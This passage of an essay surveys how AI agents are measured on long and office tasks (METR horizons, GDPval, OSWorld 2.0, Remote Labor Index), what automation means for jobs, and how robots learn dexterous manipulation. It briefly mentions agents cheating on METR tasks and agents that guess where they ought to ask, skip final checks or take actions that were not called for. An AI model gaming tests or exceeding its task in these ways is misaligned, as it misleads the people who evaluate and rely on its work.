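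The 2020 examples for sensory perception included self-driving systems that misread a stop sign with bits of tape on it, and the human ability to picture a caller's surroundings from background noise. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for vision and 6 for hearing. Office work requires less perception, since much of it means reading a screen. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *OSWorld2.0* that difficulty operating the screen is no longer the main reason computer-using agents fail.

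Berruti and colleagues illustrated problem solving with a home robot that notices a blown light bulb and either replaces it or calls someone. They thought this needed common sense or a general ability to simulate what might happen, and knew of no system with either. Agents can now write their own simulators, as Claude Fable 5 did for the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a game has more fixed rules to simulate than an office does.

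The 2020 list counted finding new ways to improve an AI system's own code as part of creativity, and this is now ordinary work at AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it, so the size of AI's contribution is still disputed.

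Social and emotional engagement has the weakest evidence either way. In 2020 some contact centres used software that detected angry callers, but Berruti and colleagues thought empathy was still a long way off. Today's chatbots hold long personal conversations, but that is poor evidence that they can calm a dispute between two colleagues. The work benchmarks below mostly assess finished work, not dealings with clients.

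### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of independent work is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. It gives the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, expressed as the time a person needs for them. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. METR estimates the horizon as follows:

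1. Its researchers collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
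3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve in the last step has this form:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the time at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and β at 1, the agent succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached about 16 hours at 50% success in spring 2026 and, according to Naam, four hours at 80%. On the same curve, the agent reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because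 measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

At its 50% horizon, an agent may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell which tasks are in which group would get much more reliable work than the horizon suggests.

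The horizon has grown very quickly, from three and a half minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The later figures are uncertain. The expanded suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes. To find where an agent starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that it does fail, and the strongest models failed very few. Small choices in the statistics then matter more. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

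METR added longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The human times in METR's new set are mostly estimates.

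The update also included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have made progress, though, as METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar" and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There were few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast the gap is closing.

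Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. METR itself acknowledged several of the differences from real work that Witkin relies on: programs mark the answers, no task involves other people or agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit the resources an agent can use. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can do a week of anyone's job. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far. Success on OpenAI's internal tasks also roughly doubled in seven months, so the benchmark seems to track the direction of progress correctly even though it misstates the level of ability.

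Naam tried to measure how far off METR's estimates are. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents, he found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. Projections on METR's scale were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap comes from the human comparison, since someone who knows a project well may work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR used. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real tasks could explain. The projections may also account for some of the gap, because Naam took them from a general index of model ability and not from METR's own measurements.

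### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, is built around 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew its tasks from their own work. According to Epoch AI's *GDPVal*, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one from the model and one from a professional. In an updated set of results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

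Unlike METR's tests, this compares models directly with experts, but only on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The 44 occupations include concierges and social workers. A model can write a social worker's case report well, but the social worker learned what to put in it by visiting the family. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

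Newer models do not always do better. Artificial Analysis runs an adapted version of GDPval and rates models by Elo points, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each document, taking 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45.

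The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark tests how well agents operate a computer. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks across desktop and web applications, and a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours on each. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.7% and a strict score of 44.3%. The strict score is closer to what an employer needs, since a payroll run with three-quarters of its steps done correctly leaves some people unpaid. The AGI Society lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra without stating which score that is, so Astra could be far ahead of Opus 5 on the strict score or slightly behind it on the partial score.

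The failures are more informative than the scores. *OSWorld2.0* describes agents that lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. People learn to avoid these mistakes in their first weeks at work. The models in that paper predate Astra, so a tester should check whether newer systems make the same mistakes.

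*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers routine office processes, based on patterns on Zapier, a service that links business applications. One task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service, along with a policy document that the agent has to follow. The agent must also find out for itself which commands each application accepts. Software then checks the final state of every system. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, it also checks for things that should not have happened, so an agent cannot pass by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right person.

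OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis gave it 69% on its own version of the test. A buyer who sees either figure needs to know which version it comes from. Neither figure compares Astra with an office worker, because software marks the results against a specification. The tools are simulated, and the specification defines a good result in advance, so the test doesn't include colleagues who change their minds.

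Agents' Last Exam extends this kind of marking to long professional tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that strong benchmark results have not led to much economically meaningful use in many professions, largely because benchmarks do not measure sustained work. Astra scored 59.3%. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a later score of 75.8% on version 1.1 of the test, from a Google DeepMind model card in November 2026. That score is an average over marking criteria on 122 tasks with a five-hour limit, not the share of tasks that an agent finished completely. The test also has to leave out work whose outcome nobody can verify. In a talk that Snorkel AI published, one of the test's creators said "Agent's First Exam" would have been a better name.

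The Remote Labor Index comes closest to judging an AI agent's work as a paying client would. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as what a paying client would accept.

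The best agents completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs when the index launched. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. These models are older than Astra, so current systems may well do better.

The scores of 16% here and 74% on GDPval can both be right because the freelance projects are long, and many need drawings, video or sound, which language models handle less well than documents. The index still leaves out much of freelancing. Its projects are self-contained, so the agent does not have to find the client, agree a price or interpret a vague request.

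### The last tenth of a job

Suppose AI does 90% of the hours in the clerk's job instantly and without mistakes. Four hours of a 40-hour week remain. The clerk can spend the other 36 hours on the same remaining work for nine more weeks' worth of deliveries, so one clerk now does the work of ten. Faster AI cannot raise this any further, because every week's worth of deliveries still needs four hours from a person. It is the limit of Amdahl's law, the formula that also restricts what extra copies of an agent can achieve:

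maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the hours that AI does)

| Share of hours AI does | Hours left in a 40-hour week | Maximum output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 times |
| 90% | 4 | 10 times |
| 95% | 2 | 20 times |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 times |

If an AI does 95% of a clerk's 40-hour week instead of 90%, it saves only two more hours but doubles the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20. Time spent checking the AI's work lowers the maximum. At 90%, if the clerk spends three hours a week on review, seven hours of work remain and the maximum falls from 10 times to about 5.7.

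Whether the wholesaler needs fewer clerks depends on demand. If it has ten clerks and the number of deliveries stays the same, one clerk is enough. If cheaper billing helps it win ten times as many deliveries, it can keep all ten. In both cases, it still needs clerks for the last tenth of the job, which might be calling unhappy customers or approving refunds. A system that learned to do that part too would remove the need for clerks, even though that part originally took each clerk only four hours a week.

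The calculation assumes that the last tenth of the job doesn't depend on the rest, but it may. Reading invoices is partly how the clerk knows which customers to ring, so each call may take longer after a year without reading them.

An employer can measure the remaining share by letting the system do the job while the clerk is away for a month. A colleague steps in whenever necessary and records how long it took and why. If the colleague spends four hours a week on this, the system is doing about 90% of the job. The recorded reasons help the employer judge whether those hours can be reduced. Better software might eliminate four hours of passing on messages, but probably not four hours of settling disputes. A month is long enough for lost notes and outdated instructions to cause problems that wouldn't show up in a one-day trial.

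### What has happened to work so far

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, so their work can help show which tasks AI does not do. The company reports that people are still central to its AI development. Agents did well at monitoring training runs but succeeded only 35% of the time at launching them, so researchers who no longer have to watch the runs may still have to start most of them. OpenAI also recorded a 77% rise in working weeks spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, as new staff arrived and existing researchers switched to that work. Agents may have freed some of that time, but the rise sped up after the company responded to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

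Saving time on one stage of research can move the delay to the next. Suppose AI saves a scientist eight hours in a 40-hour week, mostly on reading and coming up with hypotheses. That would allow 25% more work of the same kind, but if the laboratory can't run more experiments than before, the extra ideas go untested. A survey that found longer lists of untested ideas would be consistent with this explanation but wouldn't prove it, since a list can also grow because a laboratory lost a technician.

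Researchers can estimate how many office jobs are missing overall by extending the pre-pandemic employment trend and comparing it with actual employment. This accounts for people companies never hired as well as those they laid off, but it does not show why the jobs are missing.

Timing can help show how much of a fall in office employment is due to AI. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a time horizon of under four minutes, so AI could not have done much to start a fall that began around then. Companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates discourage hiring. Any estimate of the gap between actual and expected employment depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. AI could still account for a growing part of that gap in later years. Some employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work, in which case AI would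 reduce employment before it could replace anyone.

Layoff counts have the reverse problem, because they record a stated cause but miss people who were never hired. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are poor, or keep quiet about it to avoid a dispute with staff.

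Call centres are a better place to look, since chatbots do much the same work. But companies can also move calls to another country, so the number of jobs may fall in one place and rise in another, and only worldwide figures would show the total.

If chatbots handled the simplest calls, one would expect a small worldwide fall in call-centre employment, but that fall would not mean they could take over the whole role. Employment could also fall because customers gave up on the chatbot or because better websites made calls unnecessary, and researchers cannot tell these causes apart from employment figures alone. Researchers could learn more by comparing call centres that adopted chatbots early with similar ones that adopted them later, and by recording which kinds of calls still reached a person.

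Employment can also change slowly while AI use spreads fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. It estimates that American users get $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. Much of that value comes from people doing their existing work or household tasks more easily, so it would not show up as lost jobs.

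### Could AI take over every role?

According to the popular description, AGI with good enough robots could fill any human role. Even if it could do all the work, the law might not allow it to hold the position. Many places require a licensed person to prescribe a drug or sign off an audit. These rules govern who may do a job, not who is able to, and legislators can change them. Until they do, a hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and keep a doctor to sign it. Whether the doctor's role has survived depends on whether the doctor still examines patients or only signs forms.

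Some customers will also prefer a person. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but people still watch Magnus Carlsen because they want to see what a human can do. People also want their athletes and friends to be human. For these roles the popular claim is false, or at least needs the words "that do not require a human being". Most customers of a delivery company do not care whether a person prepares the bill. If they prefer a human clerk because the clerk understands their complaint, that preference may fade once a system understands it equally well, or once the human service costs much more.

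People may keep doing work that AI can do if AI costs more. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent achieves a given improvement more cheaply than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had meaningful horizons, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

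The trial used a single contest whose entrants had already found the easy improvements, and newer models may do better. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers there said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. A wholesaler would not pay $600,000 a year to replace a clerk, but the clerk's tasks are simpler and need far less computing.

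Companies may also be slow to hand over work because they do not trust the result, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued after Claude Mythos Preview set a record time horizon. Some of that caution would disappear after a few years of reliable service. The rest is reasonable as long as agents guess when they should ask, because the owner has to apologise to the hotel for a wrong bill and cannot tell in advance which bills the agent guessed.

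## Giving a robot skilled hands

An AI agent can check a wholesaler's delivery charges, but the wholesaler also employs people who lift crates off shelves, pack them into a van and notice when a bottle is leaking. To do their work, an AI would need a robot with dexterity, meaning the ability to handle varied objects with controlled grip, force and finger movement. Dexterity has proved much harder to develop than mathematical ability. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) remarked that by the end of 2025 language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write the answer down with a pencil.

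### Why hands are harder than mathematics

In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but much harder, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old child. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still rather bad at it and a machine can catch up quickly. We misjudge how hard the older skills are because we use them without conscious effort.

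In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's evolutionary age cannot fully explain why it is hard for computers. Communication between animals is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Erdil also argues that evolution cannot have stored the skills themselves in the genome. Recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes. He concludes that evolution must have produced a very good learner. He estimates that the brain has roughly the raw computing power of one AI chip, so on this view robots mainly lack a good enough way of learning to move.

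The rival explanation is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written for one another. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody can put it into words. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time was about one year long and had taken most of a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a comparable set for robots would take about 100,000 years.

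That figure shows the size of the gap but is a poor forecast, because data collection can speed up. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines recorded 22 years of data in four years.

Computer vision offers a rough test of the two explanations. Seeing is about as old as moving and just as useful to an animal, so the evolutionary account suggests that it should have stayed hard for machines for as long as moving has. But in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that people stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox after about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects. Those networks had large collections of labelled photographs to learn from, which favours the data explanation. The two explanations are still compatible, because a better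 learner needs less data, and a child learns to use a spoon without anything like 100,000 years of practice.

Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. This is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which ability machines will gain next, but skilled robot hands are still hard to build.

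### Building the hand

Most working robots don't have humanlike fingers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the dominant design is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two flat fingers that open and close. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. The other common choice is a suction cup, and parcel packaging has changed over the years to suit it.

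A simple gripper is strong and cheap, but its shape rules out some tasks. Physical Intelligence wanted its robot to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but did not attempt it because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The same gripper could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

Jointed fingers would help, but they are hard to make strong. Suppose a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle has to push with 20 newtons, about the weight of a full two-litre bottle. The knuckle needs a turning force of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 newton-metres. A motor small enough to fit in the finger might supply only 0.02, so the designer adds gears with a ratio of 80 to 1. The gears make the finger 80 times slower than the motor. They also multiply the motor's resistance to being pushed backwards by the square of the ratio, or 6,400, so when the fingertip bumps into a table, the finger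 barely gives way and the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in the gears also keeps light contacts from reaching the motor, which could otherwise serve as a crude touch sensor.

The alternative is to put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables called tendons, much as a person's forearm muscles do. The fingers can then be slim and light. But a tendon that runs 1 centimetre from the centre of the knuckle has to pull with 160 newtons to produce the same push at the fingertip. Tendons under that load stretch, rub against their guides and eventually break, and a technician has to keep adjusting them.

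The number of fingers involves a similar compromise. Boston Dynamics gave its humanoid robot Atlas a four-fingered hand, after an earlier version with three. To use a power drill, a hand has to grip the handle firmly while pulling the trigger. With a thumb and three fingers, the thumb and two fingers can grip while the remaining finger pulls. A fifth finger would steady a heavy handle, but if each finger needs three motors, it would also add three motors, their wiring and several joints that can fail. Leaving it out makes room for larger motors in the other fingers. This looks like a good trade for lifting parts in a factory, but not for tasks such as playing the piano.

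Brooks argued in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. He has sold robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled ones, so he has an interest in the argument, but he has also seen many robot hands break.

### Touch, and doing without it

To show how much people rely on touch, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after the researchers numb her fingertips. She can still see the match, move her fingers normally and sense the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

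The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some kinds respond to steady pressure and reveal shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it.

Robot touch sensors are usually grids of pressure pads. In another design, such as GelSight, a small camera films the inside of a soft gel pad, and software calculates shape and force from how the gel deforms. The soft surface wears out because it rubs against everything the robot picks up. A packing robot that makes ten grasps a minute for 16 hours a day makes 9,600 grasps a day, so a sensor that lasts 100,000 grasps would wear out in about ten days. Since wear depends on use, a sensor's life in grasps is more useful to a buyer than its life in months.

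Touch sensors also differ so much that recordings from one kind may be useless for another. *FTP-1* (2026) addresses this with a single policy (the trained program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) for many kinds of touch sensor. Sharma (2026), in *Self supervised tactile perception for robot dexterity*, works on learning from unlabelled touch readings. This matters because people can't look at a grid of pressures and name what caused it, as they can name what is in a photograph.

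Brooks thinks sensors are only part of the problem. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already spent a century finding ways to record, store and play them back to people. No such technology exists for touch. Companies that train robots on video of people's hands are therefore leaving out the most important data, and Brooks thinks more video will not make up for it.

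Later events weakened that argument. Brooks had cited a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson as examples of what robots could not do. Within about three months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had assumed that using a key and spreading peanut butter required force sensing, but the company's robots did both with two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the policy learns to estimate force from those images.

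But the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, after up to nine hours of recorded practice for most tasks. A camera also can't see a key at the bottom of a pocket. Vision seems to replace much more of touch than Brooks expected, but probably not all of it.

### Separating balance from the hands

A humanoid robot must keep its balance when it leans over to pick something up. Many designers give this job to a separate program. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that controls 15 joints in the legs and waist. The program receives instructions such as "walk forward at this speed" or "lower the chest to this height" as numbers, and works out the leg movements itself.

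The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, in two stages. They first trained a "teacher" program that also received data on whether each foot was touching the ground, which a real robot would not have. A "student" program then controlled the simulated robot using only the readings available on the real one, while the teacher supplied the correct movement for each situation the student encountered. Throughout, the simulator swung the robot's arms about using recordings of human movement, so the controller learned to compensate with the legs. In tests on 4,096 simulated robots at once, the chest was off its target height by 2.8 centimetres on average, compared with 5.7 and 13.0 centimetres for two earlier controllers.

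Simulation works much better for legs than for hands, which helps explain why robots can do backflips but struggle with laundry. Goldberg explains that handling an object involves changing contacts, slight bending of soft materials and friction that depends on microscopic roughness, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Separating hand control from balance control has a drawback, because each affects the other. A robot pushing a heavy door, for example, has to lean into it. In the design by Niu and colleagues, the policy that controls the hands can also command a squat or a lean, which the balance program carries out. Holson would avoid much of the problem by putting arms on a wheeled base, which does not fall over when the power fails.

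### How a robot learns a movement

Training a robot to fold towels usually begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a second copy of the robot's arms, and folds a towel hundreds of times. Software records the camera images and the position of every motor as training examples.

The next step is imitation learning. A neural network receives the images and motor positions from one moment of a recording and predicts the operator's next movements. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its predictions closer to what the operator did, much as training a language model adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token. Most systems predict a short sequence of movements at a time, known as a chunk, which makes the motion smoother.

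A robot trained by imitation can get into positions that no operator ever reached, a weakness that a language model's training mostly hides. If the robot grabs the towel slightly off-centre, the network may have no example of what to do there, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. If each one-second chunk has a 1% chance of leading somewhere unfamiliar, the chance of avoiding this over a two-minute task is 0.99^120, or about 30%. Operators therefore also record recoveries from mistakes, or take over when the robot goes wrong and show it the way back. The balance teacher corrected its student for the same reason.

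After imitation, some developers use reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task by itself, a person or program scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to good scores more likely. This can make a robot faster or more reliable than its operators, which imitation alone rarely does. Physical Intelligence used it on real tasks in November 2025 with a model called π*0.6. But practice on a real robot is slow. At two minutes an attempt, a robot working nonstop can make 720 attempts a day with a towel, and somebody has to put the towel back each time.

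The main sources of training data each leave something out:

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images with exact robot movements | Speed, and usually any sense of force for the operator |
| Sensor glove | Finger movements with touch readings | The forces in the person's arm |
| Video of people | Huge variety | Forces, and precise finger positions in three dimensions |
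| Simulation | Millions of cheap attempts | Accurate friction and soft materials |
| Robots already at work | Real objects and real consequences | Variety, since most repeat one task |

Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that carries a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and touches the objects, so its sensors record the contact while the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. The glove records much better data than video does, but someone has to wear it for every minute of recording.

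Video is easier to collect in bulk. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August a model first trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of a person's waking life. That is roughly 600 times less than Goldberg's 100,000 years, and the video contains no robot movements. The announcement was a company press release, which is weak evidence of how well the method works. But Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models learned more from human video as the models grew, so the data shortage may ease even if nobody finds a way to record touch.

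### From an instruction to a movement

A network that has learned only from towel recordings cannot respond to a request about a teapot. The usual remedy is a vision-language-action model, which is first trained on text and images and then learns to output movements as well. Google introduced the approach with RT-2 in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. It did, although none of its robot recordings included her. The model had learned who she was from the web and how to move a can from the robot recordings.

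Many companies now use this kind of model, including Figure, Unitree and Nvidia, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. Physical Intelligence's π0, which *Household Help* explains, works roughly like this:

1. A vision network turns the camera images into lists of numbers in the same format as the language model's tokens.
2. The model receives these together with the instruction, such as "fold the towel", and the current positions of the robot's joints.
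3. It also receives 50 action tokens filled with random numbers. Each token stands for the robot's whole movement at one moment.
4. The model estimates how to change the random numbers to make them more like a sensible movement, and the software changes them a little. It repeats this until 50 usable movements remain.
5. The robot carries them out, takes new pictures and starts again.

If the robot makes 50 movements a second, each round covers one second. Suppose the value for one joint starts at a random 90 degrees and should end at 30. The software lowers it by 6 degrees in each of ten equal steps.

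Starting from random numbers helps when operators demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network trained to predict one best movement would average the two routes and knock over the cup. Different random starting points can instead lead to either route, and both work.

The large language model is too slow to work out every small motion, so developers often attach a smaller network to do it. In π0.7, from April 2026, the language model has four billion parameters and the part that generates movements has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

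Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports the clearest signs so far that such a model can combine old skills in a new task. The team asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it had never practised. The team later searched the training data and found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. Given just the request, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

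The team also had the model fold laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which they had no folding data. It did as well as expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience on other robots but were folding with these arms for the first time. The operators were working through an awkward machine, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with people using their own hands.

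Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models, but outsiders may soon be able to check more of them. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that on 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence and its rival Generalist both opened waiting lists for online access to their best models. Google had run one for over a year. Customers of Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) programme can upload recordings from their own robots and train the model further on them.

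### The touch-dreaming experiment

Niu and colleagues tested whether touch helps a humanoid robot if its policy learns to predict what it will touch next. Each robot hand gave 1,062 pressure readings, about a sixteenth of the number of receptors Brooks counts in a human hand. An operator in a virtual-reality headset recorded the training examples.

Their policy learns by imitation, with an addition. During training it must also predict the forces in the finger joints and the touch readings over the next few moments. To do this well, the network has to keep track of what the hand is touching and how firmly, which is also useful for choosing the next movement. The researchers call this "touch dreaming". The total error that training reduces is:

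total error = movement error + λ₁ × force error + λ₂ × touch error

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the predictions count. Raw touch readings are mostly zeros and noise, so the network predicts a compressed version of them. A second network, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's, supplies the correct compressed version. Without this slow copy, the network could make prediction trivial by compressing every touch into the same numbers. The robot doesn't use the predictions after training.

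The researchers tested it on five tasks:

- inserting a T-shaped block into a base with 3.5 millimetres to spare
- sliding a book to the edge of a table, gripping the overhanging part and putting it on a shelf
- folding a towel that might start in any of three arrangements
- squatting to pick up a scoop, then scooping cat litter into a bin
- carrying two cups of tea to another table

For comparison, the researchers trained two versions of ACT, a standard imitation-learning method, one with touch readings and one without. Each method had 100 attempts, 20 at each task.

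The paper reports that touch dreaming raised the average success rate by 30.0 percentage points over the better ACT version, a relative gain of 90.9%. Together, these figures imply that success rose from about 33% to about 63%. An average score that gave credit for partly finished tasks rose less, from about 58% to 75%, so the ACT robots had often got most of the way through a task before failing.

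Each method had 100 attempts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. If the attempts were independent, the true gap is probably between about 17 and 43 points. The results for single tasks are much less certain because each is based on only 20 attempts.

The comparison does not show that touch dreaming caused the whole gain, since the new policy differed from ACT in other ways. In the tea task, ACT often picked up both cups and then failed to turn and walk properly. The researchers think their policy did better because it had a separate output for walking. They therefore tested versions of their policy with parts removed on two of the tasks, the block and the towel. Adding touch readings without the predictions gave no consistent benefit, and the average success rate was slightly lower. Adding the predictions helped, and predicting the compressed readings gave a success rate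 30% higher, in relative terms, than predicting the raw ones. This is good evidence for the method on those two tasks, and it suggests that touch sensors are not enough unless the policy learns to use them.

Most of the litter videos on the project's website, *Humanoid Touch Dream*, were filmed while the robot's left hand kept losing its connection. The hand stopped working altogether soon afterwards.

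### What better reasoning would solve

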